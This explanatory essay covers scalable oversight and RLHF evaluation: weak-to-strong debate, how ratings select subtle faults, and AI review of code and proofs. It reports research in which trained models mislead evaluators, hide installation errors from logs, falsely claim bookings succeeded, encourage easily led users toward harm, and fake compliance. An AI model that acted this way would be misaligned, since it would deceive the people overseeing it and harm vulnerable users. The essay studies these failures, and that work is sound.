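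Engels and colleagues used lines fitted to these ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseer was weaker than the model it oversaw. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. The success rate generally fell as the gap widened. At a gap of 400 points in general rating, it was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge guessing at random.

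If stronger models are no better at winning debates, as the flat results for debaters suggest, a judge who stays the same should do about as well as before when the debaters improve. The low success rate would then come mainly from the judge's own weakness. Debate may protect the judge because each debater has an opponent who can expose false claims, while a rater reading a single answer has no such help.

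Researchers with a correct answer key can use the game to measure how success varies with ability, but not to estimate what share of faults a human rater would find. The judge is told that one of the two debaters is defending a wrong answer, whereas a rater may see one faulty output in fifty and not know which one it is. A weaker language model is also a poor stand-in for a layperson. It may answer tax law questions better than a layperson would and still miss a contradiction that the layperson would notice at once.

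## Models trained on the approval of their raters

When a rater misses a kind of fault, she approves outputs that contain it, and developers then train the next version of the model on her approval. Better data or a larger model can make obvious faults rarer, but when training on her ratings removes them, the faults that remain are the ones she is worst at finding.

### How ratings select faults

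Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 have an obvious fault, 50 have a subtle one and 750 are sound. A rater rejects 90% of the obviously faulty answers, but only 10% of both the subtly faulty and the sound ones. The developer trains the model to imitate the answers the rater approved, so that it produces each kind in the same proportions, and then repeats the process with new answers. RLHF works less directly, through a reward model, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

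| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an obvious fault | 20% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Answers with a subtle fault | 5% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Sound answers | 75% | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Share of faulty answers she rejects | 74% | 35% | 14% |

The share of the model's answers that are faulty has fallen from 25% to 6.5%. But if the same rater checks the finished model for the developer, she will reject faulty answers barely more often than sound ones.

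The subtle faults persist because the rater rejects them exactly as often as she rejects sound answers. Training makes a fault rarer relative to sound answers only if raters reject it more often, and makes it more common if they reject it less often. For example, an invented quotation can make a wrong answer look better supported than an honest one. If raters approve 95% of answers with invented quotations and 90% of sound answers, the ratio of the first kind to the second grows by about 6% each round and by about 72% over ten rounds.

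Agreement with the user may work like this. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Flattery can become obvious when it is extreme, and OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

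In the example with 1,000 answers, correctness was a search attribute for the rater before training but not afterwards. Whether it becomes an experience or a credence attribute depends on whether the rater can discover the remaining errors by using the output. If accountants rated the online shop's code, double-counted refunds and security flaws might both survive training, but the accountants would later discover only the refund errors. A security specialist could still find the security flaws by inspection, because the accountants could not see those flaws and so did not train the model to avoid them.

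### More convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers harder for people to reject. In their reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 3,800 words by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

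Collecting human ratings throughout training would have been too expensive, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, most of them simple.

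| Before → after training | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The last row covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in false approvals doesn't come from the trained model failing on harder problems. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

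The evaluators kept trying after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and seemed better supported, sometimes by evidence it had made up. Its faulty programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often.

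Wen and colleagues also trained models on a correct reward, given only for the right option in the reading task or for a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than they had with the substitute rewards. Since the training was otherwise similar, this suggests that the substitute rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the earlier increase in false approvals.

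The comparison is clearer for programming, where evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy better. In the reading task, the correct reward ignored the quality of the argument. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure, which counted as not approving. Poor explanations of both right and wrong answers may therefore account for some of the difference in false approvals.

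### Flaws in the experiment

The reading experiment had a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that neither reward model saw the passage when scoring an answer, so both could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The model in training saw only about the first tenth of a typical passage. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question.

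Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the missing and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from access to the passage.

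This failed replication covers one of the three set-ups and leaves out the human study. The improved model still got 28% of questions wrong, and people might have found those wrong answers more convincing than before. The programming experiment had milder problems. Its length limits cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and some of the longer solutions, which may have encouraged dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

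Wen and colleagues told their critics that the missing information was deliberate, because real raters also work with limited information. That reasonably describes a rater with three minutes to check a long passage. But it does not justify hiding most of the passage from the model during training, because the model could not learn to answer correctly from text it never saw.

The reading experiment is best understood as an extreme case. The reward model could not check answers against the passage, so correctness was a credence attribute for it, and training made the arguments more persuasive without making the answers more accurate. When the reward model could check the passage, accuracy improved. These results fit the account of how ratings select faults, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. We can also learn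 little from them about expertise, since Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability.

### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater may also lack evidence because she doesn't see much of the model's work. For example, she sees a chatbot's answer but not the web pages it read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) derives mathematically what RLHF rewards in such cases.

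One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software. The rater sees a log of what happened, but the assistant can keep error messages out of it. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the assistant may not have tried it, or it may have failed and hidden the error.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to the rater, a failed one is worth −10, and a failed one with a hidden error is worth −12 because it is harder to repair. Suppose also that the installation succeeds 60% of the time and that, when the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure. She then values that log at 0.25 × −12, or −3.

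| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 2 | 2 |
| Tries and hides any error | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Does not try | 0 | −3 |

Showing errors is best, but hiding them earns the highest ratings, so training would teach the assistant to hide them, even though the rater is careful and already suspects that something is wrong. Showing errors would earn the higher rating only if she were more than 83% sure that a log with no mention of the installation concealed a failure. An expert who saw only that log would have the same difficulty.

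Lang and colleagues prove a more general result. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

When the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not really the best, and the best behaviour does not look best, the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. The rater must therefore overestimate the first more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation "deceptive inflation" and the smaller underestimation "overjustification". The assistant that hides errors shows deceptive inflation. An assistant that fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work shows overjustification. The proof that at least one of these problems must occur assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

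Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues trained a reward model that accounted for the rater's limited view, and the assistant then learned the best behaviour in three of four small simulated tests. In the fourth, it still hid errors. The ratings there fit more than one account of what the rater wanted, and more ratings of the same kind would not have shown which was right. The method also requires the developer to know what the rater believes when she reads each log, which is unrealistic for most real tasks.

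### Users whose feedback a model can exploit

Developers can also train a chatbot on feedback from its users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users played by other language models. (Carroll also co-wrote the critique of the reading experiment, which accepts that training on user feedback has made real products mislead people.)

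In one test, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error, so during training it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would eventually find out that she had no ticket, but only after giving her feedback.

Another test used therapy-like conversations with users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Some users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were easily led, gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged them. The rest seemed more independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

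A developer could easily miss this. A random sample of 100 conversations would include an average of two with exploitable users, and there is a 13% chance it would include none. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

Taxi drivers in Athens similarly took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. A passenger who knew the city could not have discovered this from his own rides. Likewise, an expert who tests a chatbot by talking to it may get good answers because she sounds like an expert. To see how it answers vulnerable users, she would have to read their conversations or pose as one of them. A driver decides to take a detour, whereas the chatbot learned to treat users differently because each kind of answer had earned approval from the users who received it.

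Paid raters are harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then exploit only weaknesses common among raters. A fault would normally lose approval if only one rater in fifty missed it, but could survive if most did.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot began to discourage users from booking at all. This fault was subtler, and the language models they used as judges sometimes failed to recognise it.

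It is hard to say how large these effects would be in practice, because the experiments used simulated users. Real people give feedback on few conversations and are less consistent, so a chatbot might not learn as easily which of them to treat differently. Williams and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as a small share of real users reward harmful answers. That seems plausible, but their experiments did not measure that share.

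### Newer models and checkable rewards

Most of these experiments used models that are small and old by current standards. Wen and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters, and Williams and colleagues mainly used one with 8 billion, though harmful behaviour also increased in a model with 27 billion.

Newer models provide some evidence, but it concerns a different behaviour. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied "faking", in which a model responds to a harmful request with an answer that looks compliant but is deliberately wrong. It compared six versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, some trained only on example answers and others trained further on preferences. The models trained on preferences did not fake significantly more often. Six versions are too few to rule out a modest effect, and a model that fakes answers to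 harmful requests does not necessarily mislead its raters.

Developers now also rely more on rewards that software can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the right answer. These checks can catch faults that raters miss. However, the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues already used a reward of this kind. Training with two simple tests made faulty programs more convincing, while training with a full set, averaging 34 tests per problem, improved correctness with much less of that effect. Like raters, tests miss some faults, which can include security flaws in otherwise working code.

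A fault that survives training need not be deliberate. In the example with 1,000 answers, the model made subtle faults from the start and kept making them. Wen and colleagues tested a method for detecting flawed programs from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model purposely trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. The faults may have involved no intent for the method to detect, or the method may not work on models trained in other ways.

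## Work that outruns expert reviewers

A developer who finds that laypeople miss too many faults can hire experts instead, but experts can fall behind as well. They may have more output than they can read, which hiring more experts can fix. The work may also be so new that nobody knows the subject well, in which case more hiring can't supply the missing knowledge. And a good enough model may make fewer mistakes on a test than the experts who wrote its reference answers.

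### More code than reviewers can read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was how many pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

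By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request was also longer.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
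|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, and roughly nine times as many as before had no human reviewer. Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but they couldn't keep up with the increase.

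Suppose a reviewer who writes a comment finds half of the faults in a pull request, and one who approves it silently finds 10%. Human reviewers at the company would then have found about 25% of all faults before the change and about 16% after it, even though none of them had become less skilled. Correctness can therefore remain a search attribute for an expert in the code she has time to read, but stop being one for the company's code as a whole. The AI reviewers may have made up some or all of the difference, but He and colleagues did not measure how many faults the AI reviewers caught.

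Quality did not suddenly collapse. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. But developers usually revert a change because they noticed it broke something, so a security flaw like the one in the online shop's search box might not show up in these figures for years, if ever. The researchers accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

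Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. Compared with other code by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, AI-written code was about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from its first review to merging. This suggests that scrutiny fell mainly because there was so much more code. However, the company may have applied the AI label more often to safer changes, and the evidence comes from only one firm, which set no limit on its spending on AI tools.

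He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can go in without human review, and keep track of the code that nobody reads. If a company does neither, its busiest reviewers end up deciding which code goes in unreviewed.

### Proofs that only specialists can check

A research-level mathematical proof can take months to judge, and only a few people may know the subject well enough to follow the steps. This difficulty arises even though every step is on the page and nothing depends on how customers behave, which ought to make a proof easier to judge than code.

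*First Proof* (2026) set out to measure how well AI systems could answer research questions in mathematics without an expert's help. Its team of 11 mathematicians posted ten questions that they had answered in their own work but not yet published, along with encrypted answers. Anyone could try the questions for a week. The team did not grade the results, so other mathematicians had to work out which proofs were right.

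OpenAI posted proofs for all ten questions on 14 February. Its chief scientist said six had a high chance of being correct, but according to Scientific American, mathematicians had already pointed to possible gaps in at least one of those six. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more, with several others still under review. The company at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It had also asked the model to expand parts of some proofs because experts wanted them to be easier to check.

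*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reported in mid-March that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, seemed to have solved six of the problems. Experts still disagreed about one of the six more than a month after the problems came out.

Some errors were well hidden. Aletheia produced two answers to problem 7, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classes one as valid and the other as containing a "highly concealed, fatal error". Howlett describes models that cite a real theorem but overstate it, or make a crucial mistake in the middle of a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that no human who knew what all the words meant would make some of these mistakes. A model's command of technical language can therefore mislead experts, much as good grammar misleads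 laypeople.

The organisers made the second round more formal. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 specialists refereed 39 proofs by four AI systems in June, without knowing which system had written which proof. Each proof had two or three referees, and they met for two days. Even with only two reports per proof, each referee had less than a day per report on average. Refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American.

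The proofs took far more human effort to check than to produce. At their meeting, the referees spent about a day and a half of specialist time on each proof. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the ProofCouncil system, one of the four, cost about $350 per problem to run, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own cost about $12.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof needed no more than minor revisions. In several weaker proofs, the referees found that the AI systems had worked through the routine parts in great detail but skipped the hardest steps. Sometimes the systems asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result. A reader who doesn't know which steps are hard could easily mistake the detail for care.

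A specialist who already has a solution can't always check a model's answer against it, because the model may solve the problem differently. On problem 5, about equations with random terms, one system found a correct proof with a new approach that impressed the referees, who had to judge it without relying on the existing solution.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports the third round's results, which the organisers released on 14 October 2026. ProofCouncil passed nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven. The problems and the scoring had both changed, so these figures don't measure progress since June. Two or three referees scored each proof from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 was enough to pass, so a proof with two referees could pass with scores of 1 and 0.

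Specialists could evidently still reach verdicts on the best AI proofs in October. We don't know how many errors they missed, because nobody planted any in the proofs to test them. The more often the systems are right, the harder it is to estimate the number of missed errors from the verdicts alone.

Checking takes even longer when nobody has a solution to compare with. *ProofCouncil* mentions a problem that one of its authors had submitted. Three outside experts judged the system's result new and its argument "likely correct". The author and these experts have since verified most of the proof while preparing a further publication, and this extra work upheld the first verdict and made the experts surer of it.

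A computer can determine whether every step follows in a proof written in a formal language, but a reader must still judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended and whether the result is worth having. A similar difficulty can arise with informal proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which tests automatic checkers on proofs from the second round, adds a separate step to check that each proof is about the assigned problem.

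Other graders compare only the final results. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a language model compared another system's results on the third round with the published answers. This comparison does not check the proofs, as the paper acknowledges, and a faulty argument can still reach a true statement.

### When the answer key is wrong

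Instead of paying an expert to judge every output, a developer can pay one to write reference answers and use software to compare the model's answers with them. This works well while the model makes many more mistakes than the expert. Once the model makes fewer, most of the mismatches counted as its errors may be mistakes in the expert's reference answers.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the expert's answer is wrong on 50 of them. Suppose also that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the expert's, and that when both are wrong, they give different answers.

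| Per 1,000 questions | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really wrong | 300 | 20 |
| Answers that differ from the key | 335 | 69 |
| Of these, answers that are really right | 35 | 49 |
| Share of apparent errors that are the key's fault | 10% | 71% |

The newer model is right 98% of the time and scores 93%. A perfect model would score 95%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing some of the expert's mistakes. If the developer trains the newer model on this key, the training will penalise 49 correct answers and 20 wrong ones.

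An expert can make mistakes in an answer key even on questions she is able to judge, because the key records what she thought on one occasion, when she may have been tired, and nobody checks it again. If the developer sends her the 69 questions on which she and the model disagree, with both answers side by side, she can correct most of her mistakes without going through the other 931. This won't catch mistakes she shares with the model, which are likely if both learned from the same faulty textbook, because they don't appear as disagreements however good the model otherwise becomes.

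Before the second round of First Proof, another specialist checked each contributor's solution for clarity and correctness, and the contributors revised some solutions in response. Abouzaid and colleagues do not say how many of the revisions corrected mathematical errors, but even contributors who had worked on the problems for their own research benefited from a second reader.

A reference answer can also be right but incomplete. In problem 7, specialists take for granted that certain mathematical objects called semisimple Lie groups have a property called linearity, which isn't true in general. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* warns that a language model could be distracted by this assumption and report a flaw that isn't there, so it adds the assumption to Aletheia's invalid proof before testing whether its checker can find the real error. An evaluator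 from a neighbouring field might well report the same nonexistent flaw.

### Authors judging attempts at their own questions

Many research questions have no single correct answer, so answers to them can't be graded against a key. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore asked people who had already studied a question to judge an AI system's attempt at it. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers on AI. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

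Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model calls and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. They gave them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and reported high confidence in their verdicts.

The agents did all the engineering without help, including literature searches and hundreds of experiments, but their judgment was much worse. They started with reasonable ideas and dropped them after small, weak tests. In the work on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they did not help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the work, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

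The original authors were unusually good judges because they had spent months on the same questions and knew which methods were hard to get right and what evidence would be convincing. Both noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early ones, which an outside reviewer could not have known. They had also seen how some of those ideas turned out, an advantage that reviewers of written proposals lacked in the study by Si and colleagues. Since the original papers were not yet public, an agent could not impress the authors by repeating their findings.

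Ordinary conference reviewers have much less information. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees reached different decisions on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have turned down about half of the papers that got in. A reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question may not find out whether an AI-written result is correct, new and useful.

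The authors may still have been biased, since they knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar failings, but two questions are a small sample. Both main papers were also plainly poor, so we can't tell from them whether the authors would have noticed one subtle mistake in an otherwise excellent paper.

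The same gap affects the agents' AI reviewers. One of them, which saw only the finished papers, raised many of the same objections as Kirgis and colleagues and did not recommend acceptance in any round. They could not tell whether it recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper regardless of quality.

This kind of evaluation measures an agent's ability well, but it can only use questions that somebody has already studied in depth. People gain most from delegating research on questions nobody has answered yet, and for those questions no author exists who can judge the result this way.

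### Delegating research that the client cannot judge

The lack of such a judge matters a good deal for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of this research, and someone would then have to decide whether the results were any good.

In the LessWrong post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, johnswentworth (2023) argued that by default people get bad results when they outsource thinking they could not do themselves. He later gave the example of his uncle, who works in the septic business and hired someone to write an app to track customers. The app was slow and full of bugs.

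Jonathan Paulson, a commenter, objected that this "proves way too much", because people outsource such work all the time. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone, and the head of Boeing could not design a whole plane, but their companies still make phones and planes that work. Paulson thinks this is possible because it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it.

In reply, johnswentworth accepted that outsourcing sometimes works but explained most of the successes in other ways. Often the client could have done any piece of the work herself, though not all of it. In other cases she is buying something standard, such as a simple will. She may not be able to judge it, but other experts can, and this limits how bad it is likely to be. A client who buys novel research she doesn't understand has neither protection.

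Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, pointed out that a client may be able to judge the outcome without understanding the work. Apollo 11 was hard to engineer, but anyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. A government could have offered a large reward for that result without knowing how to build a rocket. A conventional trial can show people that a vaccine works even if they could never have designed it.

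In another comment, Simon Fischer noted that nobody needs to know how to code to see that software is slow and buggy. In reply, johnswentworth said that his uncle did need to know how to code to tell which developers were competent. The app's quality was therefore an experience attribute for the uncle.

The two sides disagreed less than they first seemed to. DirectedEvolution agreed that alignment research has no sign of success as clear as watching astronauts land, and that a bad solution can seem compelling. He argued that without a way to check solutions, we could trust a human's no more than an AI system's. johnswentworth answered that people can become better judges by studying the problem themselves, so they may be able to safely delegate more. That seems right, although a model may improve faster than its client learns.

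Jan Leike is more optimistic. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he claims that evaluation is easier than generation in most domains, including alignment research. A shopper can pick the smartphone she prefers without being able to build one, and a fan can see who is winning a match she could never play in. But evaluation can be too hard even when it is easier than generation. The referees in the second round of First Proof would probably rather have checked a proof than found one, and may have missed errors anyway.

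Leike's plan depends on the more modest claim that a reviewer can confirm flaws she couldn't find herself. For example, a reviewer who could never find a bug in a large program may be able to confirm it once someone shows her the line and an input that makes it fail. In alignment research, somebody else, possibly another AI system, could point out the flaws, and the reviewer would need to recognise them as real. Her p then depends on how many flaws the helper points out and how many of those she can confirm. If the helper points out 80% of flaws and she correctly confirms 90% of those, she catches 72%. If the helper still points out 80% but she can follow only 20% of the explanations, she catches 16%.

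Leike does not think this works equally well for everything. He expects people to do worse as more layers of assistance separate them from the work, and he doubts we have a good way, even now, to tell which economic policies are good. He also says it is hard to know when to trust the assistant.

What a reviewer knows about the author also matters. Far more research proposals could convince a reviewer than are sound. Most human researchers are trying to find the right answer, so their convincing proposals are much more likely to be sound. A model trained only to convince the reviewer would offer no such reassurance.

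In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. A researcher reading a colleague's paper usually has good evidence that the colleague was doing his best, so she can miss a few flaws in the text without much risk. She may not have that evidence about an AI system. She could then need a higher chance of catching flaws in its work to be equally safe in approving it.

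Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of evaluating alignment research depends on the kind of research. Much of it is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Researchers can also check some of it with formal methods. He is more worried about conceptual research, where people can do little except think about the arguments, and where human experts already disagree about which work is good. He suggests automating the empirical work first and using it to develop better ways of judging the rest.

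The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues fits the first part of this view, since experts could confidently judge two pieces of empirical AI research. But the experts needed months of earlier work on the same questions to judge them this well, and neither piece was conceptual.

Empirical research has the further advantage that experiments can reveal reviewers' mistakes. Scientists have often established things that no expert could have confirmed by reading a proposal, because experiments eventually showed which ideas led to correct predictions. The truth of those ideas was an experience attribute for the scientists. Peer review without such tests is a weaker guide, because researchers, like models, can learn what reviewers like.

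Some alignment proposals make predictions that researchers can test on today's models. Others make predictions about far more capable systems, and evidence from weaker systems may not carry over to them. If the only decisive test is to build such a system and see whether it does serious harm, researchers could discover that a proposal is wrong when it is too late to act on the result.

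## How AI help and lost skill change the evaluator

An evaluator's p can change even if the model she judges stays the same. If an AI assistant points out a fault that she can confirm, an experience or credence attribute can become a search attribute for her. But if she relies on the assistant to find faults, she may get worse at finding them herself, which matters whenever the assistant is wrong or switched off.

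The founder of the online shop can't see that the revenue query subtracts refunds twice, and a technical explanation from an AI reviewer wouldn't help him much. Suppose the reviewer instead gives him the example of a customer who buys a $50 lamp and returns it. The shop should have earned nothing from that order, but the query reports −$50. The founder can run the query on that one order and see that the result is wrong, so for this fault, correctness is now a search attribute for him. An assistant could also raise his q, such as by comparing each month's figure with the accountant's books and telling him about the $4,000 gap.

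Let h be the probability that an assistant points out a fault, c the probability that the evaluator confirms a fault it points out, and u the probability that she finds one it missed. With help, her p is

hc + (1 − h)u.

Suppose an evaluator finds 40% of faults on her own (u = 0.4) and confirms 90% of those the assistant shows her. If the assistant points out 80% of faults, the share she detects, p, rises from 0.40 to 0.80. If she also stops looking carefully and u falls to 0.1, p is still 0.74. With an assistant that points out only 30% of faults, p would be 0.55 if she kept looking carefully but 0.34 if she didn't, which is lower than the 0.40 she detects without an assistant.

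### From sandwiching to AI critics

To test whether such help works, researchers need someone who knows the right answer. Ajeya Cotra's 2021 post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* led to an approach called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task where the model is better than some people and worse than others. A medical model might know more than a crowd worker but less than a doctor. The crowd workers try to get good answers out of the model without the doctors' help, and the doctors then check the results. Researchers can also create the gap artificially by letting the supervisors read only the abstract of a paper that the model and the final judges can read in full.

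A commenter on Cotra's post expected the supervisors to end up with answers that only looked good to them, because people can't reliably judge outcomes. Sandwiching doesn't prevent this, but the doctors can measure how often it happens, as long as they still know more than the model.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in 2022. Non-experts who could question an unreliable chatbot answered test questions better than either they or the chatbot did alone. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out faults in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did by itself. Models of this kind that report more of the real faults also tend to report more imaginary ones.

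### Evidence helps more than verdicts

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked raters whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdict for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is probably a little high, because the researchers chose a confidence cut-off that worked about best on these same sentences.

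They then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's work. On the 280 uncertain sentences, search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who saw only this material did better than unassisted raters when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong.

When the fact-checker was right, raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, so they gained little overall. Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts avoided this over-reliance but did not improve accuracy either. Evidence may work better because a rater can read a quotation and decide whether it supports the sentence, whereas a bare verdict gives her nothing to check.

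When raters with evidence judged the uncertain sentences, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. However, these raters worked later than the unassisted raters they were compared with, and some had practised in between. In a further round, unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped these more practised raters, and showing them the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters may therefore find that it stops being useful a few months later.

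### Fewer corrections of the model's mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help on a wider range of tasks, including recognising lies, biased answers and unsafe plans. The study collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions and took the most common answer among three raters. In one form of help, raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. In another, Gemini split a question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about.

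| Accuracy of raters' joint answer, without → with help | Possible answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. Their verdicts on detailed plans for AI agents come closest to measuring p. They recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the method. They also raised fewer false alarms about safe plans when they had help.

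In the test about lies, when Sonnet's top choice was wrong but its list included the right answer, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, which is worse than chance. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top choice, so the wrong answer must have looked more convincing to them too. In a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so raters had little to do except approve them.

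Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not prove that the help caused these changes. On some questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted raters, so raters may have seen worse advice than the comparison implies. In one test, both methods of help raised accuracy on questions about bias by more than 30 percentage points.

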